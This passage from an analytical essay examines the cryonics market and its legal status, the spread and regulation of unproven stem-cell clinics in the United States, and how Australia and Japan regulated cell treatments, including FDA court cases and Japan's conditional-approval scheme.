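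In 2024, Alcor charged about $200,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 to preserve a head, plus membership dues of $17 to $100 a month. Michigan Public reported in 2016 that organisations such as the Cryonics Institute usually charged $40,000. Tomorrow Biostasis charges members about €50 a month, which does not cover the procedure.

Stodolsky thinks providers have neglected a much larger market. In a *New Scientist* competition that offered a free freezing or a trip to Hawaii, 28% of those who responded chose the freezing, and in another survey, 22% of Germans could imagine it for themselves. He blames marketing that in effect targets atheist millionaires and puts off women, and he wants funeral directors to sell cryonics. But imagining a free service is very different from buying a life insurance policy and signing a long contract. He reports that asking people to suppose that doctors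 had already revived someone hardly affected their intention to sign up, which suggests that better evidence would not persuade many more people to sign up.

His prediction that the Cryonics Institute would stagnate looks too pessimistic so far. The institute had about 1,160 members at the end of 2014 and nearly 2,000 ten years later, even excluding the people in storage, growing by over 5% a year. Alcor fits his account better. It had 1,397 members at the end of 2021 and gained only 45 in just over three years, while the number of people it had in storage rose by 59.

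Mohammed suggests that the COVID-19 pandemic increased interest in cryonics by making people more aware of death. If it did, the effect was small, since Alcor had fewer than 1,400 members after almost two years of the pandemic. She also cites Alcor's 2020 income of $15.6 million. But 1,400 members paying the highest dues would contribute less than $1.7 million, so most of the money probably came from other sources, such as donations.

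Publicity seems to have had a clearer effect than the pandemic. The Cryonics Institute gained five members in 1997, 41 in 1999 and 100 in 2005, and credits the early growth to its first website. Fear of death cannot have increased twentyfold in eight years. But the institute then recruited between about 45 and 110 members a year until 2016, while internet use grew greatly.

The low enrolment shows that fear of death alone does not create demand. John Brinkley's goat-gland practice treated more people than these providers have living members. His patients and people who drank Radithor could hope to feel better within days, whereas cryonics members receive only hope while they are alive. Ordinary people may be more willing to buy a little vigour now than a small chance of another life in several centuries.

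### How providers sell it

Alcor has traditionally avoided expensive advertising and relied on members to recruit people they meet. But on its website in 2024, Alcor described membership as "surprisingly affordable" and quoted a supporter who compared cryonics to taking an experimental drug when it is the only chance left. Dennis Kowalski, president of the Cryonics Institute, also argued that people have nothing to lose, saying in Star Tribune's *Frozen for the future* that those who don't try are going to be "worm dirt".

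Many sellers and members are candid about the odds. A member quoted in the same article called cryonics "a long shot", and providers acknowledge that nobody has yet been revived. Sellers' wording is more often misleading than their account of the odds. Alcor calls the people it stores "patients", but "Human Remains" in its contract, the *Cryopreservation Terms and Conditions*. Max More, its former chief executive, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *200 Frozen Heads and Bodies Await Revival at This Arizona Cryonics Facility* that Alcor would hold them "for as long as it takes", which no organisation can guarantee.

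Supporters can also oversell the science. The Cryonics Society announced the survey of doctors with a headline that 28% thought brain revival was possible, but left out the 47% who found it implausible. It also said that the medical consensus was growing, although there was no earlier survey of doctors for comparison.

The limited evidence on buyers seems to contradict Mohammed's worry that cryonics targets old and terminally ill people. Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists* summarises a survey of 244 people, mostly from online cryonics groups. Their average age was 43, about 85% were men, 55% had fully signed up, and most did not seem especially afraid of death. The sample was not representative, and people may understate their fears. Still, a typical member appears to be a healthy enthusiast making a long-term bet, and the need for life insurance favours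 such people. Only a minority join while dying, and they have the greatest need for a plain account of the odds.

### The law

Mohammed found no American federal law that mentions cryonics. Providers rely on state versions of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which let people donate their bodies for research. A donation gives a member's wishes some legal protection from relatives who would prefer a burial, though it does not prevent disputes. When the baseball player Ted Williams died in 2002, his children disagreed over whether he had wanted cremation or cryonics. The children who favoured cryonics produced a handwritten note with his signature, and Alcor stored his body.

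In 2004, Arizona legislators considered a bill that would have placed cryonics under the state funeral board and stopped Alcor from using the anatomical-gift law, but it did not pass. A 2017 Arizona law requires companies that handle donated bodies to have a licence, but exempts Alcor.

The requirement to wait for legal death protects patients but worsens preservation. In 1987 a California coroner said that Dora Kent, aged 83, might have been alive when Alcor removed her head, though he later conceded that he could have been mistaken. In a survey of doctors by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 44% thought that preservation should be allowed to begin before the heart stops if the patient has chosen assisted dying and is already unconscious, while 29% disagreed. L would be close to zero for these patients, but a provider would have a financial interest in the death of someone who was still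 alive.

British Columbia's funeral law forbids anyone to sell the storage of human remains on the expectation that they will be resuscitated. People there can still sign up with an American provider. The law sensibly targets the claim of revival, but it applies equally to a seller who promises revival and to one who honestly describes it as a remote possibility.

In 2016, an English court heard the case of a 14-year-old girl who was dying of cancer and wanted to be frozen. Her mother supported her, but her father, whom she had not seen for years, initially objected. The girl was too young to make a valid will. Mr Justice Peter Jackson gave her mother the sole right to decide what happened to her body, and stressed that he was settling a family dispute, not ruling on whether cryonics worked. The girl died soon afterwards, and her body went to the Cryonics Institute. The hospital complained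 that the volunteers who prepared her body were disorganised and poorly equipped, and the judge suggested that the events showed a need for regulation.

Mohammed proposes uniform but flexible American rules, based on existing law, so that buyers understand the procedure is experimental. Lyon (2025), in *Let's Be Cool About It*, also argues for oversight to protect consumers, in anticipation of better methods of preserving whole bodies.

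There is a good case for letting adults buy cryonics. The procedure cannot injure a person who is already dead, buyers spend their own money, and the hope of revival may comfort them. Greely thinks cryonics is an incredible waste of money, but not fraud if sellers are honest, and he points out that people are free to waste money in other ways. Buyers' heirs lose an inheritance, but they had no right to it.

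Inspecting cryonics providers need not restrict people's freedom to buy their services. Customers cannot check after they die whether a provider keeps its promises, and their relatives may not be able to either. Independent auditors could check the trusts and the nitrogen levels every year and publish the results. Such audits would have exposed the failure at Chatsworth years before 1979.

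## How stem-cell clinics spread in the United States

Stem-cell clinics give people cells, or products that supposedly contain them, for conditions ranging from arthritis to Alzheimer's disease. Few promise a longer life outright, but they offer ageing people the prospect of renewing a worn-out body. Two Californian clinics treated thousands of patients, and they had well over a thousand competitors. The main cryonics providers, over a much longer period of sixty years, have signed up about 4,000 living members. Researchers have counted the stem-cell clinics at two different times, so the market's growth can be compared with what regulators were doing.

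### What the clinics inject

A stem cell can copy itself or develop into a more specialised cell. Those in an early embryo can become any type of cell in the body, while those in adult tissues have a narrower range. Stem cells in bone marrow, for instance, make blood, which is why bone marrow transplants work. Gizmodo's *The Skeevy Stem Cell Industry Is Booming* (2021) describes these transplants as the one major proven use of stem cells. Doctors use such cells to rebuild a patient's immune system after chemotherapy. The Niche, the blog of the stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler, mentions this approved use in *2 FDA warnings to perinatal firms including Platinum Biologics paradoxically provide hope* (2025).

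In *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, Turner (2021) examined the websites of 1,480 American businesses that run stem-cell clinics. About 45% sold cells from the patient's own bone marrow for uses other than making blood, and 30% sold cells from the patient's own fat. Many used donated birth tissue, such as umbilical cord (24%) or amniotic tissue (18%). Another 15% did not identify the cells. Ninety-nine businesses sold exosomes, which are tiny packets that cells release.

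*United States of America v. California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc* (2024), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, describes how the two Californian clinics processed fat. A doctor removed it by liposuction and spun it in a centrifuge to separate out the blood and anaesthetic. Enzymes then took 30 minutes to break down the fibres holding the cells in place. The clinics spun the mixture again, threw away the fat cells, and washed and filtered the rest. The resulting liquid, called stromal vascular fraction, contained stem cells, many other kinds of cell and some debris. Patients received it by injection, drip or inhalation.

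One treatment typically cost $8,900, and a package of twelve cost $41,500. The package cut the price per treatment by 61%, to about $3,460, but buyers committed to all twelve before finding out whether the first one helped.

Bone marrow transplants lend credibility to these products, much as George Murray's success with thyroid extract did to other gland extracts in the 1890s. But a cell that rebuilds blood won't necessarily rebuild cartilage. Turner describes some early studies of joint disease and arthritis pain as encouraging, but says the businesses had no convincing evidence from controlled trials for what they sold.

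### From 351 businesses to 1,480

In 2016 Turner and Knoepfler searched the internet and found 351 American businesses selling unproven stem-cell treatments at 570 clinics. By March 2021, Turner had found 1,480 businesses with 2,754 clinics. The second search was wider and used better techniques, so some of the increase comes from clinics the first one missed. Turner still thinks much of the growth was real, because many companies had announced that they had just opened or had added stem cells to their services. Even if the first search missed half of the businesses then operating and the second missed none, the number would still have doubled in five years.

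There seems to be no national count newer than Turner's from 2021. *An analysis of stem cell training programs for physicians in the US* (Ellythy, Addani and Master, 2025) uses Turner's figures to describe the market's growth. In The Niche's *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand* (2025), Knoepfler estimated that perhaps 300 firms had been selling injections of fat-derived cells. Turner had found 437, but Knoepfler's estimate is too rough to show a decline.

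Only 89 of the 1,480 businesses, or 6%, advertised stem cells for ageing itself, while 85% offered to relieve pain and 47% to treat orthopaedic problems such as worn joints. About 9% offered to treat neurological diseases, 37 businesses targeted adults with Alzheimer's disease, and 23 marketed treatments for children. Many businesses fall into several of these groups. Most customers are therefore probably more worried about pain or joint problems than about death.

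The number of sellers quadrupled in five years, but bad knees did not become four times as common, which suggests that sellers create much of the demand. This evidence is limited because Turner counted sellers, not patients, and some of the new clinics may have been competing for the same customers.

Entering the business was easy. Fewer than a quarter of the sellers presented themselves mainly as stem-cell or regenerative medicine clinics. The rest included pain clinics, 88 podiatry practices and 77 chiropractors, which could offer stem cells to their existing patients. The Californian company's founders also ran a network of affiliated doctors, who bought a cell-separating device called the "Time Machine" for about $30,000. Treating four patients at $8,900 each would more than cover that price.

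Other companies sold training. Ellythy and colleagues found 14 courses, which lasted from one day to a year and cost $4,919 on average. Six of the training companies promised to help doctors market their practices or increase their income, and one course was for doctors who wanted to switch to cash-paying patients. The researchers traced 92 clinics connected to the instructors and found that 61 offered unproven treatments. A doctor could finish such a course sincerely believing that stem cells were ready for routine use.

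### Seminars, testimonials and borrowed science

In *The Stem Cell Hard Sell*, Knoepfler (2016) described a free "educational" seminar that a clinic held in a hotel. About 30 people came, most of them elderly, and arthritis was the most common complaint. Staff in scrubs gave everyone a clipboard with a credit application on top. The speaker told a story about illness in his family and asked the audience to close their eyes and think of things they could no longer do. At the end, he had them close their eyes again and picture themselves doing those things in six to twelve months.

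The treatment, an injection of amniotic stem cells, cost $5,999, with $1,000 off for anyone who signed up that day. The speaker also offered monthly payments of less than $100, which would take more than four years to pay off the discounted price, even without interest. The speaker said that the treatment had no side effects and that the FDA had approved it, which Knoepfler doubted. The organisers had recognised Knoepfler and may have toned down their pitch as a result.

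The speaker's most impressive claim was that 90% of patients had improved by at least half. Without a comparison group, that figure is weak evidence that the cells worked. Joint pain comes and goes, and people tend to seek treatment when it is bad. Someone whose pain averages 5 out of 10 might sign up in a week when it reaches 8, and would probably feel over a third better later without any treatment. Patients' expectation that a $5,000 injection would work could add to the reported improvement, as could their reluctance to admit they had wasted the money.

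Clinics use gentler methods on their websites. *Weighing up the evidence used by direct-to-consumer stem cell businesses* (Cook, Richey and colleagues, 2021) examined the websites of 59 businesses in the south-western United States. All but one had textbook-style explanations of stem cells, and 42 had patient testimonials, all positive. Twelve mentioned celebrities, often athletes.

Twenty-one of the businesses cited scientific papers, 261 in all, nearly all from respectable journals. But only six papers, about 2%, directly supported the treatment on sale by reporting tests of the same kind of preparation in people with the same condition. Most of the others concerned medical uses of stem cells, but they reported tests on animals, for example, or used a different type of cell or lacked a control group. Patients could have confirmed that the papers were genuine, but to see that most did not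 directly support the treatment, they would have had to read them closely and know how the clinic prepared its cells.

Trial registration can work in the same way. Researchers list studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government website, but a listing does not mean the government has judged the study safe or well designed. Registered trials were not a common sales device on the businesses' websites, as only four of the 59 mentioned them. Another five mentioned unregistered trials. The Californian clinics called their work "patient-funded investigational research". Turner (2026), in *Digital Archiving of Direct-to-Consumer Marketing Claims*, warns that some studies that charge participants are little more than marketing. Such studies can also draw patients away from proper trials.

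Critics who name clinics can face legal threats. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main scientific society, once asked the public to submit the names of clinics and planned to question the clinics about their ethical and regulatory oversight. Turner reports that the society gave up the plan after hearing from the clinics' lawyers. Patients lost a source of information that many could have used more easily than a list of scientific papers.

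### Injuries

The best-known injuries happened in Florida. In 2017, doctors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that three women aged 72 to 88 had lost most or all of their sight after a clinic injected cells from their own fat into their eyes. They had macular degeneration, which damages central vision but rarely causes total blindness. The clinic treated both eyes on the same day, although treating one first would have limited the damage if something went wrong. Each woman had paid $5,000. A study of the procedure was listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, and some of the patients thought they were taking part in research.

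Donated products carry a further risk, because one contaminated batch can reach many patients. In 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 12 people in Texas, Florida and Arizona had developed bacterial infections after receiving products made from umbilical cord blood. All 12 were hospitalized, but none died.

Nobody knows how common such injuries are, because there is no reliable count of the people treated and clinics have little reason to report bad results. Turner notes that, according to the FDA, patients and doctors probably underreport these results. When the agency inspected the Californian clinics in 2017, it found they had not properly documented harmful events after treatment.

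A clinic can also honestly say that it has never seen a serious injury even if its treatment carries a considerable risk. If the true risk is 0.6%, the chance that 500 patients in a row will escape injury is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. So even after treating 500 patients without a serious injury, a clinic cannot confidently rule out a risk of one in 170. That risk might be acceptable for a treatment that restores someone's ability to walk, but it is not worth taking for one that may do nothing.

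### When a patient's own cells are a drug

Federal law defines a drug as something intended to treat disease or to affect the structure or function of the body. Taken literally, this definition covers almost any tissue a surgeon puts into a patient. Since 2001 the FDA has therefore sorted human cells and tissues into three levels of regulation by how risky it thinks they are.

The FDA does not regulate tissue that a surgeon removes and puts back into the same patient during the same surgical procedure. A vein graft is a typical example. The agency reasons that this is no riskier than surgery in general.

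Other tissue needs to meet only the rules against spreading infection if it satisfies several conditions. One is "minimal manipulation", meaning that processing must not change the tissue's relevant characteristics. Another is "homologous use", meaning that the tissue must do the same basic job in the recipient as in the donor. Moving skin from an arm to a damaged face is homologous because it still does the job of skin. Tissue that fails a condition and has no other exemption is a drug or a biological product, and its maker needs premarket approval.

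How these distinctions apply to fat depends on what one compares. Body fat cushions and supports. A lawyer explained in Scientific American's *Unproved Stem Cell Clinics Proliferate in the U.S* that breaking fat down so that it can no longer do this counts as manipulating it. But the individual cells that a clinic extracts may be much the same as they were inside the fat. Clinics argued that the law should compare the cells they injected with those same cells before removal, while the FDA argued for comparing them with the whole piece of fat.

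In 2018 the FDA sued the Florida company, US Stem Cell Clinic, and the California Stem Cell Treatment Center. The FDA had an easier case against the Florida company. Bloomberg Law's *Stem Cell Clinic Loses Appeal to Run Without FDA Oversight* (2021) reported that several patients had gone blind, and inspectors had found that the clinic did not keep its workspace sterile or test its product for contamination. A judge ruled for the FDA in 2019 and ordered the clinic to stop selling the fat treatment until the agency approved it.

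The clinic lost its appeal in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. US Stem Cell Clinic, LLC* (2021). The exemption for surgery applies to anyone who removes tissue from a patient and implants "such" tissue in the same patient. The judges read "such" tissue as tissue in its original form, so the exemption did not cover the clinic, which removed fat but injected an extract of it.

On homologous use, the judges agreed with the clinic that they should compare stem cells with stem cells, whose normal function, the clinic said, was regeneration. But the clinic had advertised the cells for Parkinson's disease, diabetes, stroke and many other conditions, which plainly went beyond what they did in fat. William Bailey had avoided FDA action over Radithor in the 1920s by leaving his claims off the packaging, but under the modern rules the Florida clinic's marketing was evidence that helped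 defeat it.

The Californian clinics won at first, when a judge ruled after a seven-day trial that they were practising medicine, not making drugs, and that their same-day procedure was exempt anyway. The Ninth Circuit reversed the ruling in September 2024. The clinics had argued that the FDA's definition of a drug was absurdly broad and that only the states may regulate medical practice. The judges replied that Congress had meant the definition to be broad, and that doctors who make and sell a drug must obey drug law.

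The surgical exemption was a closer question. The majority found the clinics' reading plausible but rejected it, mainly because it would have let clinics put cells through any amount of risky processing without oversight, as long as they finished on the same day. The third judge thought the rule was genuinely ambiguous but deferred to the FDA's interpretation.

The clinics then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court's docket for *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States* (2025) shows that it refused on 14 October 2025. This was eight years after the Californian clinics were inspected. A refusal does not mean that the Court agrees with a ruling, and it sets no national precedent. Still, appeals courts covering California, Florida and Washington, D.C., have all sided with the FDA on such treatments.

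### The case for the clinics

California Stem Cell Treatment Center told the Supreme Court in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that its doctors were performing surgery. Law360's *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States* (2025) reports that the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons supported the company, arguing that the ruling would wrongly give the government control over a patient's own cells. This objection has some force, because surgeons can introduce a new operation without premarket approval and the trial judge had found that the same-day procedure did not biologically alter the cells. It is reasonable to ask why a few extra steps in a centrifuge should make such a large legal difference.

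The extra steps add risks, including contamination. A patient's own cells can also be dangerous in the wrong place, as they were for the three women in Florida. The FDA can approve such products, and the Ninth Circuit pointed to Zynteglo, a treatment made from the patient's own stem cells, as one that went through the agency's process.

Patients have a simpler argument. Someone with severe arthritis may have tried painkillers and exercise and want to avoid a knee replacement, which is major surgery. They may think a few thousand dollars of their own money is a fair price for a chance of relief. Many would still pay if the clinic told them the chance was unknown, and it is hard to call that irrational.

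The weak point is that clinics could have found out what the chance was. A longevity drug may take decades to test, but changes in pain can appear within months. If half of treated patients improved substantially, compared with 30% after a sham injection, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, by the trial-size formula given earlier. If the 90% success rate quoted at Knoepfler's seminar were real, and half of patients improved after a sham, about 17 in each group would be enough, though a careful investigator would want more.

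The Californian company treated thousands of patients, so it could have run a trial of its method, although sham liposuction would have made the trial awkward and somewhat unpleasant. Cell treatments are hard to patent, so clinics have less reason than drug companies to pay for trials. A failed trial could also end a profitable business.

### Enforcement discretion, 2017 to 2021

From November 2017 until the end of May 2021, the FDA used enforcement discretion, choosing not to act against some conduct that the law already forbade. This gave clinics time to find out whether their products needed approval and to apply for it, while the agency concentrated on those that posed the greatest risk.

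The FDA's pause in its crackdown failed to bring clinics within the law. Perrone, in *US stem cell clinics boomed while FDA paused crackdown*, reported for the Associated Press that none of them had won approval by the time it ended. Turner says few had even asked for guidance on whether they needed approval.

It is less clear whether the policy caused the market to grow. Turner thinks many businesses saw that they were unlikely to face serious action and used the period to start selling. The timing fits, but the market was already growing in 2016. Turner had only two counts, the first from more than a year before the policy began, and these are too few to tell whether growth sped up after November 2017. No similar country without the policy is available for comparison.

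When the FDA's enforcement discretion ended, most of the businesses Turner had identified went on selling, and new ones kept opening. If the policy had been sustaining the market, some of them should have left. Clinics more likely paid attention to how often the FDA acted, and it had always acted rarely.

Turner counted 14 warning letters and 24 milder "untitled" letters during the period. Even if each went to a different business, they reached fewer than 3% of the 1,480 he found, or less than 1% a year. The agency also wrote to about 400 others to say it had noticed their advertising. A clinic that treated two patients a week at the median advertised price of $4,000 would take in about $416,000 a year. Its owner could reasonably have decided to keep operating unless a warning letter came.

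The mix of products on sale changed. According to Scientific American, 61% of the businesses in the 2016 survey used fat-derived cells, compared with 30% in 2021. The number selling them roughly doubled, from about 214 to 437, but the number selling other products grew much faster. The FDA had sued two prominent fat-cell companies in 2018, so newcomers may have chosen bone marrow or birth tissue to avoid similar lawsuits. They may also have preferred a product that comes ready to inject and requires no liposuction. Either way, rules aimed at one procedure can leave sellers free to switch to another.

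### Warning letters and a $5.1 million judgment

The FDA has since frequently targeted birth tissue products. Its warning letters *Innate Healthcare Institute* (2025), *New Life Medical Services, LLC* (2025) and *Blue Horizon International, LLC* (2026) all concern umbilical cord products. These cases are legally easier for the agency than cases about fat, because the cells come from a donor and the surgical exemption can't apply. But the process is slow, and the FDA sent New Life its letter 16 months after inspecting it in May 2024.

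In August 2026 the FDA sent a letter, *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), to the head of a group in Scottsdale, Arizona. Cook and colleagues had listed R3 as one of the country's three main stem-cell franchises. According to the FDA, one company at the site made and labelled umbilical cord products, and another distributed them along with a cord blood product from an outside manufacturer. The agency told R3 that all four products were unapproved drugs and unlicensed biological products, and that it had found significant violations of manufacturing standards.

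Acting against a supplier makes sense because one supplier may serve many clinics, and a contaminated batch could reach them all. But a warning letter carries no fine and does not close a business. In it, the FDA tells the company to correct the violations or risk further action, such as a lawsuit. Lawsuits can take a long time, as those filed in 2018 did.

The FTC polices sellers' claims, so it can avoid much of the argument over what counts as a drug. With the state of Georgia, it won a judgment of about $5.1 million against the founders of the Stem Cell Institute of America and related companies, which had marketed injections for joint pain. That is about 1,000 times the average advertised price of a treatment in Turner's survey, $5,118. A penalty this large should worry a clinic far more than a letter, but the FTC has brought few such cases.

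It is hard to predict what federal regulators will do next. DiSabatino's *What to watch human cell and tissue product regulation* described the Trump administration's signals in 2025 as seemingly contradictory. The FDA has continued to send letters, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., supports "medical freedom", the idea that patients should be able to choose treatments with less government interference.

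### Florida's 2025 law

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the courts. Since 1 July 2025, Florida has allowed doctors to give stem-cell treatments that the FDA has not approved, if they are for orthopaedic problems, wounds or pain. Both houses of the legislature voted unanimously for versions of the law, according to The Niche's *New Florida stem cell law risks far more consumer harm* (2025). Mullin, writing in WIRED, reported that other states were interested in allowing such sales. (Montana has gone further and licenses clinics to sell experimental drugs.)

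The law does not mention ageing, but it covers the conditions that most clinics already advertise treatments for. Turner's survey found 333 clinics in Florida, more than in Texas, which has several million more people. The law therefore permits, under state law, much of a trade that already existed.

Florida's law sets conditions, listed in the Florida Senate's *Stem cell therapy* (2025). The cells must come from an accredited, FDA-registered facility, and a laboratory must check that they are still alive after thawing. Every advertisement must state, in its largest type size, that the FDA has not approved the treatment. Patients must sign a consent form that covers the risks and alternatives. The law also bans the use of tissue from aborted fetuses.

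Florida Politics' *Florida expands access to regenerative medicine with new stem cell therapy law* reports supporters' claim that the measure would help patients who want safe alternatives for chronic pain and injuries. The rules on facilities could well prevent some infections, and the notice gives patients better information than seminar speakers who tell elderly people that the treatment has FDA approval. Knoepfler thinks the law is too risky and has little benefit. His objection is stronger on effectiveness than on hygiene, because clean, living cells from an accredited laboratory may still fail to help a patient's knee.

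Some of the conditions could reassure patients too much. Registering with the FDA does not mean the agency has approved a product, but Cook and colleagues found clinics that mentioned "FDA-registered" facilities in ways that could mislead. States also cannot exempt anyone from federal law, so a Florida doctor who follows the new rules and injects living cells from a donated umbilical cord into an arthritic knee may still be using what the FDA considers an unapproved drug.

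Florida's law requires a report on whether the cells survived thawing, but it does not require doctors to record whether their patients got better. Recording patients' outcomes would have given the state an inexpensive chance to learn whether these treatments work.

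## How Australia, Japan and Italy regulated cell treatments

Before Florida, other places had let doctors sell cell treatments that no drug regulator had approved. Australia left doctors free to treat patients with the patients' own cells, and tightened the rule only after a market had grown. Japan required clinics to register their treatments, and let companies sell some cell products before proving that they worked. Italy had no such policy, but its judges gave patients access to an unproven treatment.

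### Australia's exclusion for a patient's own cells

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's counterpart to the FDA, regulates many cell products, such as donated blood stem cells, but it excluded cells that a registered doctor collected from a patient in their care and processed for a single treatment of that patient. As McLean, Stewart and Kerridge (2015) point out in *Untested, unproven, and unethical*, any registered doctor could therefore offer such treatments. Australia's written rules thus gave clinics an exemption similar to the one American clinics had sought in court without success.

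*The limited application of stem cells in medicine* reports that the number of private clinics rose from two to more than 40 after 2011. McLean and colleagues found that a joint injection cost at least $9,000, before consultations and cell storage, and that a treatment for autism cost $12,000. Three clinics offered payment plans of $60,000 to $70,000 over seven years. Medicare, Australia's public insurance scheme, covered none of these costs.

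A comparison with the United States casts some doubt on the obvious explanation that the exclusion caused this growth. Australia had about 24 million people, so 40 clinics meant one for every 600,000. The 570 American clinics that Turner and Knoepfler found in 2016 meant one for roughly every 570,000, although the FDA claimed authority over many of those clinics' treatments. It rarely used that authority. The researchers counted clinics in different ways, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that a rule regulators seldom enforce may restrain sellers little more than no rule.

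The exclusion also allowed clinics to advertise treatments made from a patient's own cells, although Australia restricts the advertising of prescription drugs to the public. In 2018 and 2019 the government narrowed the exclusion and barred clinics from advertising these treatments directly to consumers.

The clinic counts above predate the reform, so researchers cannot tell from them how many sellers later closed, switched to other products or moved abroad. The advertising ban also makes later counts harder to interpret. Researchers usually find clinics through their websites, so they could mistake a clinic that deleted its claims but kept treating people for one that had closed. To tell the two apart, they would need treatment records, or sales figures from the laboratories and equipment makers that supply the clinics.

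### Japan's conditional approvals

Two Japanese laws took effect in November 2014. One covers products that companies sell, and the other covers treatments that clinics provide.

The first law created conditional approval. According to *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*, a company must show that its product is safe and can reasonably be expected to work. It may then sell the product for a limited time while it collects more data, after which the regulator decides whether to grant full approval. The government hoped this would make Japan a world leader in regenerative medicine.

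The first product to use the scheme was HeartSheet, a sheet of cells grown from the patient's own muscle, which surgeons placed on the heart. The company Terumo made it for people with severe heart failure whom standard treatment no longer helped. According to *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025), Terumo had tested it on seven patients without a comparison group. After 26 weeks, the share of blood that the heart pumped out with each beat was unchanged in five patients and lower in the other two.

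The government approved HeartSheet in September 2015 anyway. National health insurance covered the treatment, which cost ¥14.76 million (about $99,000). There was no comparison group, so nobody could know whether the patients would have been just as stable without the sheet, even if a failing heart that gets no worse in six months is arguably a good result.

Terumo had five years to supply data on at least 60 patients treated with HeartSheet and 120 others. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* reports that it had recruited fewer than ten halfway through and the government gave it three more years. Terumo submitted data on 49 treated patients and 102 others. These data did not show that HeartSheet delayed death from heart disease or improved the heart's pumping. In July 2024 the health ministry announced that the product did not qualify for full approval,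 and Terumo stopped selling it the next day, almost nine years after the first approval.

This result does not prove that HeartSheet was useless, because the study was too small to detect anything but a large benefit. If 30% of the 102 comparison patients had died of heart disease during the study, the rate among the 49 treated patients would have had to be about 12% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The comparison patients were also simply untreated people with similar conditions, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine*, so the groups may have differed in other ways. At the listed price, treating 49 people would have cost insurers and patients about ¥720 million.

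Hakariya and colleagues think the refusal shows that the scheme worked in the end, but doubt that HeartSheet should have entered it. Their doubt matters more, because a regulator that demands almost no evidence at the start must rely on the company to produce it later, and a company already selling its product has less reason to hurry.

The gene therapy Collategene had better evidence when it won conditional approval in 2019 for severely blocked leg arteries. In one small randomised trial, ulcers shrank in all 11 treated patients but in only two of the five who received a placebo. If the treatment had no effect and 13 of the 16 patients would have improved anyway, the chance that the other three would all be in the placebo group was under 2%. Yet the company failed to confirm the benefit after approval and withdrew the product. The result came from one subgroup in one of several trials, and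 the more subgroups and trials there are, the more likely it is that at least one will show a striking result by chance.

Two other products were still on sale under conditional approval in November 2024. In the trial of Stemirac, a stem-cell treatment for spinal cord injury, 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a standard scale. The trial had no comparison group, and people often recover some function in the months after such an injury. In the trial of Delytact, a virus that attacks brain tumours, 12 of 13 patients were alive after a year. Of the first four cell and gene products to receive conditional approval, two had left the market and none had yet received full approval.

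In March 2026 the ministry conditionally approved two more products, Amchepry for Parkinson's disease and ReHeart for heart failure. They were the first products in the world made from iPS cells, which are adult cells that scientists have returned to an embryo-like state. The research group behind HeartSheet did the work that led to ReHeart, and its trial of the iPS cells had treated eight patients. A month after the approvals, the drug-safety group Medwatcher Japan (2026) asked the government to cancel both and review the scheme.

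News On Japan's *First Parkinson's Patient Receives iPS Cell Treatment at Kyoto University Hospital* reported in October that the first patient to receive Amchepry since its approval was already back at work. Her return to work is little evidence of how well the product works.

The ministry issued its first detailed guidance on conditional approval in March 2024. New pricing rules followed in January 2026, after the pricing advisory council backed halving the profit allowance for conditionally approved products, according to headlines in Pharma Japan's *Japan Sets New Pricing Rules for Conditionally Approved Regenerative Medicines*. An industry group warned that this could discourage research. It could, but lower prices for unproven products also give companies less reason to seek approval on thin evidence.

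### Registered clinics

Under the second law, clinics do not need approval for their treatments. A clinic writes a plan, gets an opinion on it from a committee certified by the health ministry, and files the plan with the ministry. For the highest-risk treatments, such as those using iPS cells, the clinic must then wait 90 days while the ministry checks them. For the two lower-risk classes, which include treatments using stem cells grown from a patient's own fat, the clinic can start once it has filed.

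Japan's health ministry (2026) reports in *Implementation of the Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine* that the number of active plans rose from 2,570 at the end of 2015 to 6,703 at the end of 2025. Plans in the middle risk class rose from 60 to 2,382. In March 2026, 98.8% of plans were for treatment rather than research, and patients paid privately for most of these treatments. The ministry notes that it has not verified the safety or scientific validity of the plans.

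About 22% of the treatment plans were for cosmetic or anti-ageing purposes. The share in Turner's American survey was much smaller, but the Japanese category is broader because it includes treatments for appearance. Clinics filed four plans in 2017 and 105 in 2025 to use mesenchymal stem cells, a type found in fat and bone marrow, for cosmetic or anti-ageing purposes, counting only plans still active in June 2026.

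A clinic can file several treatment plans, so the number of plans may exceed the number of clinics. More than half of the plans use platelet-rich plasma, a concentrate of the patient's own blood that dentists and joint clinics often inject, and fewer than a quarter use mesenchymal stem cells. The register shows that the market kept growing after registration began, but it has no count from before the law, so it cannot show whether the law made the market grow faster.

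The committees were supposed to filter out bad treatments. *The malignant niche* (Sipp, 2017) described their review as only nominal. In 2025, committees run by private associations and foundations handled about 700 of the roughly 1,080 new treatment plans, while those run by universities and public bodies handled 13. A private committee may be competent, but one known to be strict could lose clients to other committees.

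### Deaths and missing reports

In September 2024 two people developed septic shock after a Tokyo clinic infused them with their own natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, to prevent cancer. They were not dying of cancer, so the argument that patients have nothing to lose did not apply to them. The clinic's laboratory had passed a sample as sterile, but a national institute found microbes in the same sample. For one of its safety checks, the laboratory grew a sample for a day and looked at it. The certified committee then let the treatment continue before anyone had properly investigated the cause.

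A woman in her fifties died on 20 August 2025 at a clinic in Ginza, Tokyo, during an infusion of stem cells from her own fat to treat chronic pain. According to the health ministry's *Administrative Actions under the Act on the Safety of Regenerative Medicine*, the clinic gave false information to the authorities and discarded the leftover product, which might have helped explain her death. The clinic changed its name, and closed in November before the ministry could order it to improve.

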